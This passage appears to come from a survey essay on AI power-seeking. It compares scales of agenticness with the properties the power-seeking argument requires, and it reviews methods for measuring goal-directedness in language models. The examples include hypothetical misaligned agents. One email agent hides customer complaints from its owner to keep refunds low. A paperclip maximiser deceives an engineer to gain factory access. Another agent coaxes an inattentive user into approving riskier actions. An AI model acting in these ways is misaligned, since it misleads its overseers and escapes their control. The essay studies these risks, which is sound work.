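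A second reply is that an AI might be averse to seeking power, as Thorstad is averse to robbing banks. Tarsney answers that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. The two should roughly cancel out, leaving the usefulness of power as the deciding reason to seek it. This answer no longer holds when developers deliberately train a model to accept shutdown, because the training gives us a reason, though not a guarantee, to expect aversion rather than attraction.

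Critics such as Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system with truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and so might not keep an arbitrary one. Bales and colleagues reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way.

Another way to avoid the problem is to give an AI a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, so that it has little use for more resources. A contributor to the forum discussion *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* replies that even a "lazy" AI might be able to build another that worked tirelessly to make 32 paperclips slightly more probable. The contributor compares it to a person in debt who can't concentrate at work and decides to take a stimulant. The reply shows that a modest goal does not guarantee modest actions, but it assumes that the lazy AI cares enough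 about the last fraction of a per cent of probability to start a new project. An AI that stopped once its goal was probably met would have no reason to build another. Salib's worry about successors also applies, because the tireless AI might not share its maker's goal.

*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* claims that the usual argument jumps from abstract properties such as "goal-directedness" to the assumption that an AI would rationally try to take over the world. A commenter defended the argument, replying that takeover is its conclusion and that finding an argument insufficient does not turn its conclusion into an assumption. The commenter still agreed that if any of the main premises is wrong, there is little reason to worry about an AI takeover.

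People on both sides can therefore agree that the conditions matter but disagree about whether future systems will meet them. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of the conditions on planning and motivation, because such systems would be useful. He is much less sure that seeking power would be rational for these systems.

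## Scales of agenticness compared with the required properties

Researchers have published several scales for scoring how agent-like a system is. These scales mostly measure how much a system can do and how closely people supervise it. They cover much less of what the system favours, and almost nothing of what might restrain it. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a system has most of the seven required properties, or that the power-seeking argument applies to it.

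### Scales of agent-like features

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
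- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review as an example. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose and read the papers, and write up the results. A more agentic system would need only the topic. Factory robots can work for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues think they lack agency because they affect only the product they are making.

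This scale is meant to anticipate harms from systems that their developers do not fully control. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from people. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) traces the new risks of agents to the same four characteristics. A chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent could hack a website itself.

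*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines agenticness as how well a system can achieve complicated goals in complicated environments, adapting as it goes and with little supervision. The paper divides agenticness into four components. *Goal complexity* covers how hard the system's goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. *Environmental complexity* is higher for a program that plays every board game well than for one that plays only chess. *Adaptability* is the ability to cope with the unexpected, and *independent execution* is the ability to work reliably with little supervision.

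Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to help people assign responsibility when an agent causes harm. In their example, a user who is not in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company deploying it could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have kept control of the money. We can identify these safeguards without knowing whether the agent favoured a trip to Japan. Shavit and colleagues explicitly distinguish agenticness from self-motivation, and they generally assume that people set the agent's goals.

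In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapt their six levels of autonomy from a scale for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. At the highest level of goal complexity, a system must be able to generate its own goals and interpret vague objectives. They profile systems such as AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving cars on these dimensions so that regulators can match rules to each kind of system. They stress that the same model could have very different profiles with different tools.

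Bent designed her scale to give researchers a common vocabulary. It sets three minimum requirements: an agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and track the state of its environment. She grades agents as threshold, intermediate or advanced on environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold for goal-directed behaviour because it has a single cleaning objective, but intermediate for temporal coherence because it stores maps and a cleaning history.

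Bent requires an agent's goals to adapt to its environment "rather than having fixed optimization targets". Read strictly, this excludes a utility maximiser, which has one fixed ranking of outcomes, so the system that best fits the power-seeking argument would not count as an agent. Bent probably didn't intend this, because one of her threshold examples is an inventory system that keeps the same core goal and adapts only how it pursues it.

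### Scales of human control

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents on five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates the levels with one agent and one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. As an *operator*, the user plans the research and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports on request.
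2. As a *collaborator*, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over its share.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it needs something such as a password or permission for a consequential step.
5. As an *observer*, the user can read a log of what the agent does and has no control except an emergency off-switch.

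The model and its tools are the same at every level. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

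*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems on five levels by how much of a program's operation the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it can also choose tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it can also decide whether the program continues. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

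They mainly argue that risks increase as users cede more control. They reviewed research, product marketing and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values. They expect it to increase the risks to some values, including privacy and safety. For example, an agent with access to a bank account makes buying things more convenient, but it can also drain the account. For other values, such as efficiency, they expect both benefits and harms, since a more autonomous agent saves more time when it is accurate but creates more errors to fix when it is not. They base these judgements on reasoning and do not give accident rates for systems at each level.

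The argument is still persuasive, and it also applies to systems that have no goals. Mitchell and colleagues recall an incident in 1980 when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. The computers had no goal of starting a war, but removing the people would have been dangerous because nobody would have caught the error.

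Mitchell and colleagues describe a risk that an agent's individually harmless actions might combine to cause harm, and they compare this risk to instrumental convergence. But such harm can happen by accident, in a system for which power would not be useful.

It is also unclear which systems belong on their highest level. The coding agent that repaired the leap-year function matches the description in their table, because it wrote new code and ran it. But elsewhere they define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", and the leap-year agent may not qualify because it needed approval for each edit. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is true only if full autonomy means more than writing and running code.

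### A philosophical account

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes five dimensions of agency that apply to animals as well as machines: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without others' help. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, which on his account involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

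Dung's account of goal-directedness comes closest to the sense in the power-seeking argument. A system is goal-directed in a minimal form if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. Bacteria meet this condition, but a pocket calculator does not. A higher form requires the system to represent how valuable different outcomes are and which actions would lead to them, and to choose accordingly. Dung contrasts this with habit, in which a system has learned which actions tend to work without representing what they lead to. A commuter who takes the same train out of habit might look just like one who compares the trains each morning, but a change in the timetable could reveal the difference.

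Dung draws tentative conclusions about power-seeking from his dimensions, though his account does not depend on these conclusions. Power-seeking seems to require at least minimal goal-directedness, because a system that aims at nothing will not systematically aim at power. Disempowering humanity would probably require long-term planning. Low autonomy and efficacy would make a system easier to stop but would not remove the danger. People could use it against others, it could deceive the people it talks to, or it might find ways to gain more of both.

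Most of these scales leave out whom an agent works for. People who use the word "agent" in ordinary life often care about this as much as about how freely the agent acts. A call-centre agent and a secret agent both serve an organisation, but the secret agent has much more leeway. An estate agent serves a client, and a free agent serves himself. AI systems can be sorted in the same way:

| Whom it serves | Little leeway | Much leeway |
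|---|---|---|
| An organisation | A bot that handles one kind of customer request | A system that takes over whole projects from staff |
| An individual user | A chatbot that answers questions | An assistant that books travel and sends emails |
| Itself | No obvious example | A system that acts on aims of its own |

The bottom right cell most concerns people who worry about power-seeking. Giving an assistant more leeway moves it to the right but does not by itself move it down. The rows are less distinct than they look, as the estate agent's commission shows.

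### Which required properties the scales cover

| Required property | Closest dimensions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences over outcomes | Goal-directedness (Chan and colleagues, Dung); goal-directed behaviour (Bent) | Partial |
| Goals large or long enough for extra resources to matter | Long-term planning (Chan and colleagues); goal complexity (Shavit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Mostly missing |
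| Preferences stable across contexts | Goal-directedness (Dung); temporal coherence (Bent) | Mostly missing |
| Search for means that nobody requested | Underspecification (Chan and colleagues); adaptability (Shavit and colleagues); control of the program (Mitchell and colleagues) | Good |
| A model of its own situation | State awareness (Bent); intentionality (Dung) | Mostly missing |
| Weak competing constraints | None | Missing |
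| Capability with opportunity | Efficacy and autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Dung); independent execution (Shavit and colleagues); the user's role (Feng and colleagues) | Good |

The scales cover planning, autonomy and capability well, which makes sense because anyone who supervises or buys an agent needs to know about them. They also cover goals, but mostly in terms of how difficult a goal the system can achieve.

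The complexity of a goal is a poor guide to whether it has a limit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count a goal as more complex if it involves many subgoals, trade-offs and conditions. By that standard, organising a wedding on a budget is a complex goal, but it ends on the day of the wedding, and beyond some point more money would make little difference to it. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is a single goal with no conditions, yet no amount of resources would be enough. A machine that could divide the paperclip goal into clever subgoals would get a high score for its planning skill, but the score would not reflect the goal's lack of a limit.

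Dung's goal-directedness comes closer to stability than Bent's temporal coherence does, because it requires a system to aim for the same states in many kinds of situation. Temporal coherence, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* singles out as unique among the attributes in the 21 works it reviews, is mainly about memory. An agent could remember every detail of a project and still favour a different outcome each day, while a system with no memory could favour the same outcome every time because the preference was in its trained parameters.

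Bent's state awareness is also different from a system's model of its own situation. A chess engine keeps track of every piece on the board but has no representation of the computer it runs on or the person who could shut it down. Dung's intentionality involves reflection, but a system could reflect on its reasons without knowing how its developers might retrain it.

Competing constraints can raise an agent's score while making it less dangerous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat "achieve X without letting Y happen" as a more complex goal than achieving X alone, so an agent that can raise a shop's sales without misleading anybody shows more goal complexity than one that raises sales by any means. Shavit and colleagues likewise include a target level of safety among the properties that can make a goal complex. This is reasonable for measuring ability, since selling honestly is harder, but in the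 power-seeking argument an agent's unwillingness to mislead people counts as a restraint.

### Six cases

Six systems show how agenticness and the required properties can come apart:

- A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees.
- A scripted support bot matches keywords to fixed replies and can reset passwords.
- A chess engine searches for winning moves.
- A coding agent repairs the leap-year function, with a developer approving its edits.
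- An unattended agent with memory answers a small shop's emails every night, keeps notes on customers and issues refunds without approval.
- An idealised utility maximiser wants as many paperclips as possible and understands its own situation perfectly, but has no tools. It can only answer questions that people type into a text window.

Each component is scored here from 0 to 3. Shavit and colleagues do not assign numbers to their components, so these scores are illustrative judgements, and another scorer could reasonably change several of them.

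| System | Goal complexity | Environmental complexity | Adaptability | Independent execution | Total out of 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Thermostat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Scripted support bot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Chess engine | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Coding agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Unattended agent with memory | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Utility maximiser without tools | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

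The judgements about the required properties are illustrative too. "Unknown" means that a description of the product does not settle the matter.

| System | Preferences over outcomes | Large or long goals | Stable preferences | Search for means | Model of its situation | Weak constraints | Capability with opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
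| Scripted support bot | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chess engine | On the board | No | On the board | On the board | No | Yes | No |
| Coding agent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Partly |
| Unattended agent with memory | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Partly |
| Utility maximiser without tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

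The thermostat has weak constraints only in the trivial sense that it has no moral constraints at all. The chess engine has several of the properties within its game. It reliably pursues checkmate and finds moves that nobody suggested, but it has no preferences about anything outside the game.

The unattended agent has the highest score, 10 compared with the coding agent's 7, because it has more resources and less supervision. It also has more opportunity to do harm. But its design establishes few of the required properties, and gives no more evidence than the coding agent's design about whether the agent has preferences of its own.

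Two versions of this agent could have the same tools and skill. One answers each email out of habits formed in training and has no preference about how the month turns out. The other prefers a low refund total and starts leaving complaints out of its nightly summary, because the shop's owner might respond to them by paying customers back. Both would score 10, and the owner could tell them apart only by studying how they behave as circumstances change or by examining how they choose their actions.

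The utility maximiser has the opposite profile. It has unlimited, stable preferences about the world, but its total is only 6. A strict scorer might lower that total by reducing its 3 for goal complexity, since it can make few paperclips by producing text. It would be at the lowest level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because the program only prints its output. It would probably also fail Bent's first requirement, which excludes simple systems that turn inputs into outputs. Bent's definition would then count a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent but not the maximiser.

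A low score would not make the maximiser safe for the people typing questions. It could choose each answer for its effect on paperclip production, perhaps by giving an engineer good advice for months and then recommending a design that would connect it to a factory. This case fits Dung's warning that a system might deceive people or find ways to gain efficacy. If the engineer connected it to enough tools, its scores for environmental complexity and independent execution could both rise from 0 to 3, which would double its total to 12 without changing its goal.

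The example shows that removing a system's tools can lower its agenticness without changing its preferences. It is not evidence about chatbots in general, because no existing chatbot is an idealised utility maximiser.

### What a single total hides

The chess engine and the utility maximiser both score 6 in total, but the chess engine gets half of its points for working without help, and the maximiser gets none for that. A regulator who knew only the total could not tell a harmless game from a machine too dangerous to connect to anything.

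Addition also lets a high mark on one component make up for a zero on another, but in the power-seeking argument a system needs all seven properties to some degree. Multiplying the marks would prevent a high mark from offsetting a zero. However, the maximiser's product would then be zero, the same as the thermostat's, because the components leave out most of the properties that make it dangerous.

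Even a single dimension can give different kinds of systems the same score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy levels combine a system's degree of control with its type of environment. A system with comprehensive control of a simulated world gets level 3 out of 5, and so does one with limited control in the physical world. The first might be running every character in a video game, and the second might be a small robot in a hospital ward. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their levels as rough guides and accept that the weightings may need to change. Their three environments (simulated, mediated by people, and physical) also don't clearly cover software that moves real money directly.

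Dung uses a stricter rule, under which one system literally has more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. Applied to OpenAI's four components, this rule ranks the unattended agent above the coding agent. It does not rank the coding agent against the chess engine, which works more independently but in a much simpler environment. Overall, the rule ranks only 5 of the 15 pairs among the six systems. This makes it less convenient than a total score, but leaving the other pairs unranked is accurate, because there is no general answer to whether a chess engine is more of an agent than a program that edits code.

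Most of the researchers don't give a total score for agenticness. Bent uses profiles, as do Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Chan and colleagues list characteristics without weighting them. Readers who want a single score have to choose the weights themselves, and the right weights depend on how they will use the score.

### Oversight and liability

Most of these scales were designed for purposes other than detecting power-seeking, so it would be unfair to criticise them for failing to detect it. A shop owner deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds needs to know how much it can spend, how it handles unusual requests and whether anybody will check its work. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, a court will want to know who could have prevented the mistake. The scales help answer these questions regardless of which outcomes the agent favours.

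Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without such gradations, regulators might apply the same rules to very different agents, burdening minor ones and supervising powerful ones too little. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), written for organisations that build their own agents, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. It traces such scales back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment, which grade machines by how much a person still does.

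Feng and colleagues go further and propose that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit a working agent, with evidence that it stays at or below a particular level. The certificate would apply only to that agent's model, prompts, tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool for changing a database would have to renew it. Requiring renewal is a sensible way to handle one problem in the maximiser example, where connecting the machine to a factory transforms what it can do.

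To check an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*. Testers first run the agent without help from a user. If it fails to reach a pass mark, they try again with simple approvals, then with advice, and so on. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to pass. The test does not fully separate autonomy from capability, because an agent designed to work alone could fail because it isn't good enough at the task. A buyer could still use the result to estimate how much of an employee's time the agent was likely to need.

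A level can also make an agent look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a user's approval. They say the two carry similar risks if the user only has to click "approve". Users who receive dozens of these requests a day may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues ask how developers could detect an agent that exploited this inattention by gradually persuading its user to approve riskier actions. An auditor could confirm that such an agent always asks for approval, as its certificate requires, without knowing what it was trying to get approved.

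## Methods for measuring goal-directedness

An auditor would have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour or look for them inside the model. Researchers have tried both approaches. Most of their methods start from Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it is a good way to predict its behaviour.

Dennett argues that we are justified in saying a fox at a henhouse wants the hen because supposing so helps us predict what it will do. No one could calculate the fox's next move from physics, but anyone who supposes that it has this goal has a good chance of guessing it. A planet's position and speed are enough to predict its motion, so supposing that it wants to go round the sun doesn't improve the prediction. Dennett calls this physical way of explaining things the physical stance.

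If a system counts as having a goal whenever assuming one predicts its behavior, then even a stone has a goal, because we can predict its behavior perfectly by assuming it wants to stay where it is. A useful measure therefore needs to test whether assuming a goal predicts behavior better than an explanation without one.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supply such a rival. On their "device" hypothesis, a system follows a rule that maps each input to an output. On their "agent" hypothesis, it does whatever serves some function that it optimises. Bayes' rule then turns the observed behaviour *b* into a probability that the system is an agent:

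$$P(\text{agent} \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})}{P(b \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent}) + P(b \mid \text{device})\,P(\text{device})}$$

Suppose an observer thinks an object moving through a maze is equally likely to be an agent or a device. If the object's path had a 40% chance of occurring under the agent hypothesis and a 10% chance under the device hypothesis, seeing that path raises the probability that the object is an agent from 50% to 80%. Orseau and colleagues illustrate the method with paths through a toy grid. The resulting probability is subjective, because an observer who started with different expectations would reach a different figure.

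*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does. The method might count a rock as an agent if it happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, because the rock is ideal for reducing the flow of water. The paper also points out that when a system has only two or three possible behaviours, a goal can hardly describe them more briefly than a list.

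### Changing the effects of actions

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of choosing if its actions had different effects. The test is to change those effects and see whether the system adapts. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit meets the definition because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock in a pipe doesn't, because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

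Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it heads right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter alters the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Heading left becomes the better choice, since the mouse will usually end up on the right. A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about the ice will switch. One that merely has a habit of going right will not, though the two looked identical before the change.

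The same approach can test whether an agent values something as an end or only as a means. Suppose the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it stands. A mouse that cared about its position only because of the cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, while one that liked the right-hand square for its own sake will keep adjusting. This would be useful to know about an AI that gathered resources, because instrumental convergence explains resource-gathering only as a means.

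A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room even if an engineer had rewired the heater to cool the room. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The program stops adapting once training ends, and the goal-directedness belongs to the training process as a whole.

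Language models are hard to classify with this test. Their parameters are also fixed after training, but a product agent built on one can read in its instructions that a tool now works differently, and a good agent will probably change its plan. It could then pass the test without retraining.

The procedure is difficult to apply in practice because the experimenter must be able to change how the world works and let the system learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues prove that it identifies agents correctly, but only under several assumptions, including that every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation. The procedure also gives only a yes-or-no answer about whether something is an agent.

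### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a graded score called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts with a utility function *U*, which scores the possible outcomes. For each average score that is achievable, the researcher finds the most random way of choosing that achieves it. This produces a family of imaginary pursuers of *U*, running from the hopeless to the perfect, so a clumsy system can still count as having the goal. The researcher then takes whichever imaginary pursuer best predicts the real system and compares its predictions with random guesses:

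$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here *π* is the system's actual policy, which gives the probability of each choice in each situation, and *π*<sup>maxent</sup> ranges over the imaginary pursuers' policies. *D* is a decision, Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is the information that bears on it, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options.

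Take a mouse that can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The imaginary pursuer that fits it best also goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, while a random guess gives each direction a probability of one half. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

A mouse that chose at random would score 0 bits, and one that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the mouse succeeds 80% of the time and scores about 0.28 bits, or 0.19 out of a possible 0.69 with natural logarithms. The score would nearly double if the mouse succeeded 90% of the time.

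A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53, because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be accidental than consistent pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one can instead give avoidance a negative score. They also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect, so the stone scores zero.

The measure was tested on a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. A program's score fell towards zero as its moves were made more random. The score also fell when the goal was enlarged from one square to four, even though the program still played perfectly. More policies achieve an easy goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence that the program was pursuing it.

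#### Why a thermostat can get full marks

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) has a maximum for any given set of decisions, which a system reaches by always taking the one best action. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off therefore gets the maximum score for the goal of keeping its room at 20 degrees. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, so a thermostat that makes one such choice a minute scores 1,440 bits in a day, while a person who makes a single perfect choice between two careers scores 1 bit.

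A thermostat correctly gets a high score because the score measures how strong the evidence is that a system pursues a goal, and that evidence is excellent for thermostats. The score does not measure how much of the world the goal covers or how far into the future it extends. The power-seeking argument, however, requires a goal for which extra resources would matter.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. A tester therefore need not wait a week to find evidence of a goal. But an agent that scores highly for tomorrow may or may not have plans for next week.

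#### Choosing what to measure

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the tester thinks to include. The agent in the earlier example answers a shop's emails and leaves complaints out of its nightly summary to keep refunds low. If the tester measures only how quickly customers get replies, this agent may score close to zero, which will look reassuring. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent.

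Counting too many things as possible goals is as bad as counting too few. Any system that behaves predictably is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, in the sense that some utility function rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would give little insight. A tester has to look at the text's effects.

The score also describes behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical programs can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of a maze. MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for computing MEG and used a grid of 40 squares in their experiments, but they expect that the computation may be unmanageable in complicated environments.

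### Use of available capability

A system can fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. MEG does not separate the two, and a language model that builds a poor tower of blocks might be doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the capabilities it has towards the goal it has been given. Their formula is

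$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

*R<sub>π</sub>* is the model's result, *R*<sub>*π*<sub>0</sub></sub> is the result of acting at random, and the maximum is the best result that a model with the same capabilities could get. Suppose the task is to stack two blocks as high as possible. Random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, a model with these capabilities could reach 17.4 cm, and the model actually reaches 16.8 cm. Its score is (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.75. A less capable model that reached 16 cm would score 1 if 16 cm was the best it could do.

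To estimate what a model could manage, Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and tested the model on those separately. Then they simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did every part as well as it had done alone. They used four tasks, each with three to five virtual blocks:

- In *information gathering*, the model builds the highest two-block tower it can. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy.
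- In *cognitive effort*, the model knows the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers of as nearly equal height as possible.
- In *plan and execute*, it must also build the two towers move by move. One move in five, on average, goes wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the work.
- The *combined task* is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

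Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, though even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring.

The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then proceeded without them and built a poor tower. GPT-4o built specified towers almost flawlessly but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out which towers to build, so its goal-directedness score was low.

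The models kept roughly the same ranking across the four tasks. The ranking also held up fairly well when the experimenters knocked down a model's tower partway through and recorded how much the model rebuilt. Encouragement had only a moderate effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell well short of what it could do.

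Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model, to some extent independent of the task. The evidence for that is thin, because the experiment tested only eight models in one blocks environment, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks across dozens of domains. The experiment also left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, because those models kept inventing the environment's responses. Developers have since trained models much more heavily on long tasks with tools, so the low effort that the tested models put into measuring may not be typical of models in 2026.

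A low score also has more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish promptly, and either habit would conflict with measuring a block ten times. The model might then be consistently pursuing a goal other than building the highest tower. The score measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, whereas the power-seeking argument is mostly about goals that nobody put in the prompt.

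### Looking inside a model

Behaviour alone can't always show whether a system lacks a goal or has one but is mistaken about the world. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to address this by examining a model's internal activity as well as its moves. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public parameters, move through mazes to a goal square. The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time.

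The mazes ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from having no walls to having dense walls. On average, the model chose an optimal step 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% of the time in the largest. It always chose an optimal step when there were no walls, but did so only two-thirds of the time in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This is what we would expect if the model were heading for the goal square rather than following a habit of moving down and to the right.

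The experimenters then added keys to the maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. In another maze, with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress, and that this association competed with its instructions.

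Researchers trained *probes*, small programs meant to read information from the model's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square of the maze with about 70% accuracy. Its maps usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but often missed the walls.

The experimenters then compared the model's moves with its apparent map of the maze, which they had decoded. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. Some of those matches must be luck, though, since a wrong step will sometimes happen to fit a wrong map. The real maze also explained the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did, at every maze size. Arghal and colleagues think this is because their method picked a single most likely position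 when the model's own representation was vague. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real maze did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to match.

Another probe attempted to decode the model's next ten moves all at once. Just before the model acted, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly at most 7% of the time, which is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but weak evidence that the model had planned that far ahead.

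A probe can find information that the model never uses. Researchers can test for this by altering the internal activity and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Arghal and colleagues tried this and found no effect when they altered single layers at the points where their probes had read the map. The model's choices shifted only when they altered every layer at once, at certain points in the text. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the map causes the moves.

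### Is there anything objective to measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither these methods nor any others can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

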